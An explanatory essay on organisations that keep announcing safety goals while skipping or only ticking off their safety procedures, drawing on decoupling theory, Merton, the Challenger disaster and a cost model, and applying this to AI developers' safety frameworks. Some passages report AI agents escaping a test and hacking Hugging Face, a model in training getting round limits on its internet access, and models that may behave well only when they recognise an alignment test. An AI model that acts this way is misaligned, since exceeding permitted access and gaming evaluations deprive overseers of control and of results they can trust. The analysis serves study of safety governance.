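# Organisations that keep stated safety goals while evading the procedures meant to achieve them

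## What does it mean to keep a safety goal while evading its procedure?

Organisations whose work can cause serious harm usually announce a safety goal and adopt procedures for reaching it. A goal is an outcome the organisation says it wants, such as operating on the right patient every time. A procedure is a step or series of steps that the organisation has committed to taking because it expects them to produce that outcome. An organisation can keep announcing its goal, and its leaders can sincerely hold it, while staff skip the steps, do only part of them, or just fill in the forms. Scholars of organisations call a gap between formal policy and actual practice "decoupling", and they have documented it in schools, companies, police forces and government agencies.

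AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, also pair goals with procedures. Many have published a safety framework, a set of rules that lists the model capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Developers mostly apply these rules to themselves. Checking whether they follow the rules requires a way to distinguish between rules that were broken, rules that were changed, and rules that never worked.

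### Four tests for evasion

Evasion means failing to carry out a procedure in substance while the procedure is in force and the organisation still claims credit for it. The word does not imply bad faith. A case has to meet four tests:

1. The organisation still announces the goal.
2. The procedure is in force.
3. The organisation did not carry out the procedure in substance.
4. The organisation still claims credit for the procedure.

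Public statements usually show whether an organisation still holds a safety goal. It can be harder to tell whether a procedure is still in force, and a sensible rule is that it stays in force until the organisation withdraws it as openly as it adopted it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, described its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was rewriting the document. Under this rule, the existing version stays in force despite that announcement, until OpenAI publishes a new one or says that the old one no longer applies.

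Most disputes will be about whether staff carried out a step in substance. Staff can follow the wording of a step and still defeat its purpose, for example by reading a safety briefing aloud to an empty room, so an outsider has to ask what the organisation said the step was for. An organisation claims credit for a procedure whenever it uses the procedure as a reason for trust, whether on a web page, in a report to a regulator or on a completed form. If it leaves out a step and says so where people would otherwise rely on that step, it has broken its procedure but has not evaded it.

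### A hospital and its checklist

A hypothetical hospital promises never to operate on the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body, and adopts a checklist to keep that promise. Before the first cut, everyone in the operating theatre stops while a nurse reads out the patient's name, the operation and the side. The surgeon and the anaesthetist check each item against the wristband and the consent form and answer aloud, and the nurse ticks the box. The hospital describes the checklist on its website and tells its board each month what share of operations had a completed checklist.

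| What happens | Goal announced? | Checklist in force? | Left undone in substance? | Credit claimed? | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed: the team reads and answers every item | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Skipped: the team starts without the checklist and the website stays as it was | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticked: the nurse fills in the form afterwards, though nobody read it out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
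| Withdrawn: the hospital announces that it has dropped the checklist | Yes | No | Does not arise | No | No |
| Useless: the team reads and answers every item, but the errors start elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the skipped and the ticked checklists meet all four tests. An inspector who counts forms against operations will notice a skipped checklist because its form is missing, but a ticked one leaves a complete record, so the same count will show perfect compliance. To discover the evasion, someone would have to observe in the theatre or interview the people who were there.

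Patients of the hospital that withdraws its checklist may be in just as much danger as patients of the hospital that skips it, but they know the checklist is no longer used and can ask why or go elsewhere. If the hospital cancels the checklist in an internal memo but leaves the web page up, it is still skipping the checklist, because it has not withdrawn the procedure as openly as it adopted it.

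Suppose the checklist is useless because the booking office sometimes copies the wrong side into the consent form. Everyone on the team does what the hospital asks, but the surgeon checks the side against a form that already contains the mistake and operates on the wrong knee.

Organisational researchers call these two failures policy-practice decoupling and means-ends decoupling. Haack and Schoeneborn, in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory* (2014), credit the distinction to Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who reconsidered the idea of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, which Haack and Schoeneborn call the "classic" notion, a formal policy exists but people do not carry it out, as with the skipped and the ticked checklists. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the policy but it does little for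 its goal, as with the consent form. Evasion is a form of policy-practice decoupling in which the organisation also keeps the goal and the credit.

A hospital can discover means-ends decoupling by counting wrong-side operations. Counting is less useful for harms that are rare or have never happened, such as those AI developers' frameworks address, because years can pass without an accident even if the procedure does nothing.

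### What AI developers promised

In July 2023 seven American companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. Finally, they promised to research societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

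Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, which makes it fairly clear whether they still stand. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) observed that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

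The promises made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 dealt more directly with procedure. The UK government named 16 companies that made them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to keep these commitments, assign people and resources to them, and be open about how they carried them out, except where information would increase risk or was commercially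 sensitive.

Two clauses are relevant to evasion. The companies may change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons, so a signatory can openly withdraw a procedure, like the hospital that withdraws its checklist. The companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, which a company could do by explaining that no outsider takes part.

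### How a safety framework works

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies and found that the same parts recurred: evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, security for its weights, protections against misuse, and conditions for halting development and deployment when the protections are insufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these parts fit together.

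OpenAI's process starts with evaluating models for risks of severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before deploying a covered model, staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance. They test a version that hardly ever refuses a request, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, because a capable attacker would try to get the same performance. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

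The developer then compares the model's abilities with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add protection or halt. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI decides using both test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

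A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, which may include training it to refuse, monitoring its users or limiting access to trusted customers. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that sets out how the harm could happen, the protection against each route to it, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk.

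At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and recommends deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse that decision. For major deployments, OpenAI then publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, though it may redact or summarise this information. The safety report that a developer publishes with a model is called a system card.

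In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. In November, OpenAI gave the Critical rating to a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

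### Who judges the steps

People at OpenAI make the judgement at almost every point in this sequence. The company wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and ran them. Its leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI investigates reports of its own non-compliance, and changes to the framework go through the same internal decision process as deployments. Outside testing of capabilities or safeguards takes place "if we deem" that a deployment warrants it, and only when suitable testers are available. A model forecast to reach Critical already needs extra safeguards, but it was up to OpenAI to determine whether Astra had reached the level at which the instruction to halt applies.

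The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the framework is so vague about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach that it "isn't much of a commitment". This vagueness makes the test of substance harder to apply. The question of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no plain answer, unlike the question of whether a hospital team read the list aloud. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether OpenAI skipped a step or carried it out but judged the result generously.

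A company that judges its own safety can still decide against its commercial interest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees) and again before release. It also says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how extensive that review is.

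A developer can also have outsiders examine its safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on selecting reviewers and on the timing, access and contents of their work. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and in March one of its staff reported on three weeks spent attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings help show whether a safeguard works in practice, which a system card alone cannot establish.

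### Why intent is not one of the tests

To prove that an organisation meant to evade a procedure, an outsider would need to know who knew that a step had not been done, when they knew, and what they wanted. Most of that evidence is in private messages and people's memories, and even with full access to it there may be no single answer. In the hospital where staff tick the checklist without reading it, the nurse and the surgeon may each assume that the other has already checked the patient's name. The manager who allows too few minutes between operations may never have timed the checklist. The director sees a completion rate of 100 per cent and believes it. The patients are no better protected than they would be if someone had set out to deceive them, even though nobody did.

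Real firms show the same mixture. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations to study how the firms responded to pressure from stakeholders. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional, or it could emerge from separate decisions without anyone planning it. The study covered stakeholder pressure in general, not safety rules, but a safety framework also divides its work among the people who run the tests, the group that reads the reports and the executive who decides.

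A definition without intent groups muddled organisations with lying ones, which is a fair objection. Motive isn't needed to find the gap, but it matters afterwards, when someone has to assign blame or choose a remedy. More time between operations will help an overworked team but do nothing about a dishonest manager. Under the test of credit, an honest organisation stops evading the procedure once it learns that staff did not carry out a step and corrects what it has told people. If it learns of the gap and does not correct its claim, that is about as good evidence of intent as outsiders are likely to get.

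## Why would an organisation that wants safety skip its own safety steps?

Explanations differ mainly in what they assume the people who skip a step know and want. A larger fine may deter a manager who has weighed the risk and decided to take it, but it will have little effect on an engineer who thinks the step is unnecessary, or on a team that has skipped it for so long that nobody remembers deciding to.

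### Keeping the goal and dropping the means

In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why some societies have much more rule-breaking than others. He separated the goals that a culture teaches people to want from the means it approves for reaching them. He argued that Americans of every class learned to want financial success, but many had little access to the schooling and jobs they needed to achieve it honestly. Merton borrowed the word anomie from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim to describe the condition of a society that stresses its goals far more than the approved ways of reaching them. He gave the example of players who care only about winning, not about winning within the rules, and so punch the other team's star when the referee isn't looking because it is an efficient way to win.

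Merton listed five ways in which people respond to goals and means. The hospital with the surgical checklist can illustrate all of them.

| Response | Goal | Approved means | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accept | Accept | The team wants the right operation and checks every item |
| Innovation | Accept | Reject | The surgeon wants the right operation but trusts her memory and starts without the checklist |
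| Ritualism | Reject | Accept | The team recites every item and no longer cares whether the answers are right |
| Retreatism | Reject | Reject | Staff have given up on both and just get through the shift |
| Rebellion | Replace | Replace | Staff campaign for a different goal, such as fewer operations, with different rules |

Evasion is closest to what Merton called innovation, which means keeping a goal but rejecting the approved way of reaching it. He did not mean the word as praise, and his innovators included thieves and fraudsters. An evading organisation also claims credit, which Merton's definition does not require.

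Skipping a safety checklist lets a hospital get through more operations but doesn't make it safer, whereas a burglar who breaks the rules at least gets the money. Organisations have several goals at once, so innovation can describe people who want different things. An executive who mainly wants to launch a product before a competitor may see a safety test as a limit on how to compete. An engineer who cares about safety may skip the same test because she trusts her own method more, perhaps releasing the product to a few customers and fixing whatever goes wrong. A penalty might change the executive's mind, but the engineer needs evidence that her method doesn't work.

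Ritualism is the reverse of innovation: people keep performing a step after they have lost interest in its purpose. Merton returned to the subject in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), describing officials for whom following the rules had become an aim in itself. Ritualists are hard to detect because their records are complete. Attempts to catch innovators can also create more ritualists. If inspectors penalise missing forms, staff who used to skip the checklist will start reciting it, but they may still not check the patient's wristband.

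Merton was writing about people, and some of his theory does not carry over to firms. A person may accept a goal or reject it, but a company can have a board that wants safety, a product team that wants to launch and a compliance office that wants complete forms, which puts it in three rows of the table at once. Merton also attributed the pressure to break rules to blocked opportunities. A large AI developer can afford any test in its own safety framework but lacks time. Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld's version of the theory, in *Crime and the American Dream* (1994), suits firms better. They argued that economic success has no end point, so even the rich feel pressure to get more, and that institutions which might restrain them, such as family and education, have lost influence relative to the economy. Researchers have tried to measure whether firms with such a culture break more rules.

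Another way to apply the theory is to look at individuals at work. In *Elasticity in the "Rules" of the Game* (2010), Judi McLean Parks, Li Ma and Daniel Gallagher studied workers who knowingly bend or break rules to meet their employer's objectives, which they called organisational expedience. They proposed three sources: conflicting expectations, unclear expectations, and more work than the time allows. A tester who has three days for a five-day evaluation faces the third, and may face all three if her manager also tells her to be thorough. The definition excludes workers who misunderstood or forgot the rule. Evasion by an organisation is broader, because an organisation can skip a step without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

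### Why keep a procedure on paper?

Organisations often keep and advertise procedures that their staff ignore. To explain this, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations have the departments, job titles and written policies they do because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Meeting those expectations brings legitimacy, which leads to money, support and less scrutiny, whether or not the policies help with the work. In one of their examples, a bus company has to run its required routes even if few passengers use them.

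Policies that an organisation adopts to satisfy outsiders can get in the way of its daily work. Meyer and Rowan considered several responses and found a drawback in each. An organisation loses legitimacy if it refuses the outside rules, and may be unable to do its work if it follows them rigidly. Admitting that its formal structure doesn't match what it does undermines the structure, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate. An organisation can avoid choosing among these by decoupling, which means keeping the policy on display while letting staff work as they see fit.

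This arrangement lasts only if nobody examines it closely. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected decoupled organisations to keep their goals vague, avoid evaluation where they could, and turn inspections into ceremonies. They also expected people to take one another's competence on trust. The hospital director shows this trust in the theatre staff by believing a completion rate of 100 per cent, and the board shows the same trust in the director.

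Safety frameworks have some of the features that Meyer and Rowan described. Once 16 companies had promised at Seoul to publish one, a signatory without a framework would have stood out. The Seoul text let companies decide whether outsiders would check their compliance, and OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is vague. But sincere developers might have written the same documents, because nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks precisely. Sincere developers and those that keep a framework for show should behave differently when following it would delay or prevent a valuable launch, because the latter have every reason to set it aside.

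Outsiders now check organisations more than they did in 1977. In the 2012 paper that introduced the term means-ends decoupling, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that pressure for accountability had made it harder to adopt a policy and then ignore it. Organisations increasingly carry out their policies, including those with no clear connection to the goal. Bromley and Powell called carrying out such policies symbolic implementation, to distinguish it from symbolic adoption, where nobody carries out the policy. Symbolic implementation can take a great deal of effort, because organisations hire staff to run the new procedures, repeatedly reform those procedures and divert resources from their main work. Bromley and Powell expected it especially where results are hard to measure.

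In the hospital, symbolic implementation would begin with an inspector who stands in the theatre and makes sure the team reads every item. The team would stop evading the procedure, but the mistakes on the consent forms would remain. The hospital would also have a good inspection report, which might make it less likely to look for those mistakes.

### How a departure becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. A presidential commission found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that the joint was faulty. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she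 had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule.

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had repeated the same sequence over several years:

1. **A sign of danger appeared.** After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design allowed for no erosion.
2. **Staff acknowledged the risk.** They treated the damage as a problem that they had to understand.
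3. **They reviewed the evidence.** Tests and calculations indicated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had found, and a second ring stood behind it.
4. **They officially accepted the risk.** The damage now counted as something the joint could tolerate.
5. **The shuttle flew and came back.** Its safe return then served as evidence in the next review.

The damage got worse as the sequence repeated. In January 1985, after a launch in cold weather, engineers found soot where gas had blown past the main ring. That summer they found that a main ring on another flight had failed to seal and gas had damaged the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed. Staff were now comparing new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

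Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the ring's radius and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He added that a safe flight did not prove the next one would be safe.

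The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and pointed out that rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers met privately and withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan interpreted this as the usual practice continuing, since engineers had to support an objection with numbers and had few that night.

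Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Two conditions supported it. The first, which she called a culture of production, was pressure over schedules and budgets so familiar that nobody had to give an order to hurry. The second, which she called structural secrecy, arose because NASA divided its work among many groups and each level of review passed a shorter summary to the one above. Senior managers therefore saw little of the uncertainty, even if nobody was hiding it.

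Someone who deliberately breaks a rule usually has a reason to conceal it. The shuttle staff wrote down the damage, presented it to their superiors and used a waiver process that NASA's rules provided. They did not think they were violating any rules, so threatening to punish violations would have had little effect. A colleague looking for misconduct to report would have found properly completed paperwork.

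The deviance in Vaughan's title referred first to the hardware, which departed from its predicted performance. The phrase "normalization of deviance" now also covers skipped steps. John Banja's *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* (2010) applies it to clinicians who come to treat breaches of safety rules as ordinary practice. A surgical team might skip the checklist on one busy day, see no harm, and within a year skip it on most days.

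Whether NASA evaded its procedures depends on what its reviews were for. Staff did what the rules required if the reviews were meant to make them examine each problem and record a decision. But if the reviews were meant to keep a shuttle on the ground when a vital part did not work as designed, they had in practice stopped doing so long before Challenger's last launch.

### When does skipping a step pay?

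Economists usually start from a decision. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated an offence as worthwhile to the offender when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. A firm considering whether to skip a safety step also has to allow for the harm that might follow, or at least for the part of it that the firm would pay for. On this view it skips the step when:

**V > (p × F) + (s × H)**

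V is the value of the time saved, p is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty. H is the expected harm that skipping adds, meaning the extra chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, and s is the share of that harm the firm bears.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a firm saves three weeks, worth $30 million, by skipping a safety test. The chance of detection is 10 per cent and the penalty is $50 million, so the expected penalty is $5 million. Skipping the test also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing $50 billion, which makes the expected harm $50 million. The firm can pay only $10 billion if the accident happens, so its share of the expected harm is $10 million. Skipping the test therefore gains the firm $30 million at an expected cost of $15 million. Society loses overall, because the expected harm of $50 million is greater than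 the firm's $30 million gain.

| Situation | Time saved is worth | Expected penalty | Harm the firm bears | Does it skip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $30m | $5m | $10m | Yes |
| Chance of detection rises to 50% | $30m | $25m | $10m | No |
| Penalty rises to $250m | $30m | $25m | $10m | No |
| Detection at 50%, but a rival is about to launch | $60m | $25m | $10m | Yes |
| Detection at 50%, but staff put the added risk at 1 in 10,000 | $30m | $25m | $1m | Yes |

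With the starting numbers, the firm stops gaining from skipping the step once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent. Competition, which makes time more valuable, and the size of the possible accident both change this threshold. A firm pays nothing for damage beyond what it can afford, so past that point its share of the cost shrinks as the accident gets worse.

The table's last row depends on a belief about the added risk of an accident, which the formula treats as a given. Nobody can look up that risk for an accident that has never happened, and staff who have skipped a step many times without harm tend to underestimate it. The formula also leaves out habit. A team that has always started without the checklist does not decide each morning whether to use it, so it may not notice a change in the penalty.

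The formula also assumes that somebody has all the numbers. In a real firm, the product team gets the benefit of an early launch, the legal department deals with the penalty, and the safety team knows most about the risk. Each can act sensibly on what it sees while the firm as a whole skips a step worth keeping. In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz distinguished firms that calculate from firms that break rules they consider unreasonable and firms that are too badly organised to comply. Penalties work best on firms that calculate, while a disorganised firm may need help more than punishment.

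### An insider's account of OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He says he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, in a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He resigned, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, and criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge.

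In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said this approach had worked well for chatbots, but that agents, which take actions in the world, need far more care. He compared OpenAI with an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. He said AI developers do not yet have that kind of protection.

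He cited two recent failures. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later, a model in training got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026).

His account gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's staff knowingly trade safety for money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He blamed their confidence, writing in a passage quoted by Mint that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". In the cost model, people with that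 outlook would underestimate the expected harm before comparing it with anything.

Vaughan's explanation fits this testimony best. Robinson described sincere people working in "perpetual sprints" under an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). This is close to Vaughan's culture of production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace made this next to impossible. He also wrote, in the extracts in thezvi, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such a colleague might have noticed risks that people who had only worked at AI developers had come to regard as normal.

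The comparison with OpenAI is inexact. Before Challenger, shuttles kept returning safely, which persuaded staff that the damage was tolerable. OpenAI's recent failures were public, and it paused training in response. Robinson also described the need for much greater care as new. Staff could have become less safe over a year without relaxing their standard, because the models had become more capable.

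Part of Robinson's criticism concerns means-ends decoupling. He warned that the latest models may recognise when they are being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend, and behave well only during the test, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If he is right, staff could run every such test faithfully and learn little about how the model will behave in use. More time and stricter inspection would not solve this, and Robinson called for new science as well as more care.

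According to press reports, Robinson's essay does not accuse OpenAI of claiming to have carried out steps that it skipped. He wrote that he wanted to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws". His testimony is therefore stronger evidence of conditions that make evasion likely than of evasion itself. The failed shutdown is the closest to an example of evasion, but it would count only if OpenAI had claimed credit for an automatic shutdown that staff had not properly put in place. If staff had built and tested the shutdown and it malfunctioned, nobody evaded the safeguard.

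OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said, according to The Indian Express. Constantin reported that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

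OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports its reply. According to Constantin, the model had failed the company's own safety tests, so OpenAI followed at least one procedure when doing so was expensive. A framework kept purely for show probably would not have led to that decision. The decision is a weaker answer to Robinson's complaint about culture, because he wanted layers of protection that would work before a problem appeared, and the pauses in training came after failures.

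Other former employees have described something closer to a deliberate trade-off. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2025) reported. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic in 2026, alleged that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that AI development needed to slow down. These accounts fit the cost model, or Merton's innovation, better than Robinson's account does.

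People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Robinson also led work on transparency, so he may have known some of OpenAI's technical work only through colleagues. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" in a response that thezvi reproduced. Achiam agreed that practices that worked for models from a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

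Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, agreed with Robinson and wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it and called the approach a "massive success". Roon argued that if scaling models much further has become too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people meant very different things by the term, and that he should have foreseen it giving "license to sloppiness". He accepted learning from experience what a developer cannot learn any other way, but objected to releasing products with flaws that staff already know about, which speeds up releases without teaching anyone much. NASA's engineers also knew about the O-ring problem, and they learned from each flight mainly that the shuttle had returned.

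## What has been measured in other industries?

Former employees such as David Robinson can describe how people come to skip a safety step, but a handful of accounts can't show how often it happens or which organisations are most likely to do it. Researchers have studied these questions using laboratory experiments, court records, company filings and pollution reports. Few studies concern safety procedures directly. Most measure something similar to evasion, such as a false claim, an illegal act or a policy that a firm announced but did not carry out.

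### False claims about missed goals

Merton expected that people who could not reach a goal by approved means would sometimes use other means. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested a small version of this idea on 154 undergraduates. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a trial run. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

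Afterwards the students checked their own work against a dictionary and, for each round, ticked a box to report whether they had made nine valid words. The researchers left the room. Students in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of dollar bills and returned the rest. Everyone put their workbook and their claims into separate sealed boxes, without a name on either. The researchers could still match the two because they had given each student a unique set of letters in an extra, final round.

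| Instruction | Students | Valid words per round (average) | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 cases |
| Make nine words | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 cases |
| Make nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 cases |

Students with a goal made more false claims even when they had no money to gain, and the difference between the paid and unpaid goal groups was small enough to be due to chance. Students were most likely to make a false claim when they had just missed the goal. Those who took money they hadn't earned almost always ticked the box that entitled them to it first, and only one kept a dollar for a round that he or she had reported as a failure. Carelessness doesn't explain the false claims, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as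 they overstated them.

The groups were small. The comparison between students with no goal and those with an unpaid one rests on six people against ten. It meets the usual standard of statistical significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence for the paid group is firmer. Most students in every group never overstated anything, and Schweitzer and colleagues noted that goals might have less effect where other people can see the work.

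Psychologists still disagree about how much weight such results deserve. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) compared goal setting to a strong medicine that managers should prescribe with care. They were answering Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed goal-setting theory and thought the critics had exaggerated the harms of setting goals. A later laboratory experiment, *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, linked unethical behaviour to high goals set one after another. Its proposed explanation was that each goal uses up some of a person's self-control, but other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the underlying effect.

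Jean Johnson, Kelly Martin and Amit Saini surveyed companies for *Strategic Culture and Environmental Dimensions as Determinants of Anomie in Publicly-Traded and Privately-Held Firms* (2011). They examined whether anomie inside a firm varied with its culture, such as how aggressively it competes and how far ahead it plans, and with its market, such as how fast the technology changes. Several of these factors were associated with higher or lower anomie. Aggressive strategy, long-term planning and readiness to change course had different effects in publicly traded firms than in privately held ones, so an investigator can't assume that a given trait is a warning sign in both kinds of firm.

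A survey of this kind measures managers' impressions of a climate and does not directly measure how many rules the firm broke. A manager who thinks poorly of her employer may describe both its ethics and its strategy harshly, which would create a link between the two in the data. It is also unclear whether the results hold across industries, which is partly why Thiam, Liu and Aston (2018) studied four of the factors in banking.

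### Successful firms and illegal acts

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that large American manufacturers were more likely to act illegally when they had performed better than their own aspirations or better than outsiders expected. If blocked opportunity drives rule-breaking, the opposite should be true, with struggling firms breaking rules more than thriving ones.

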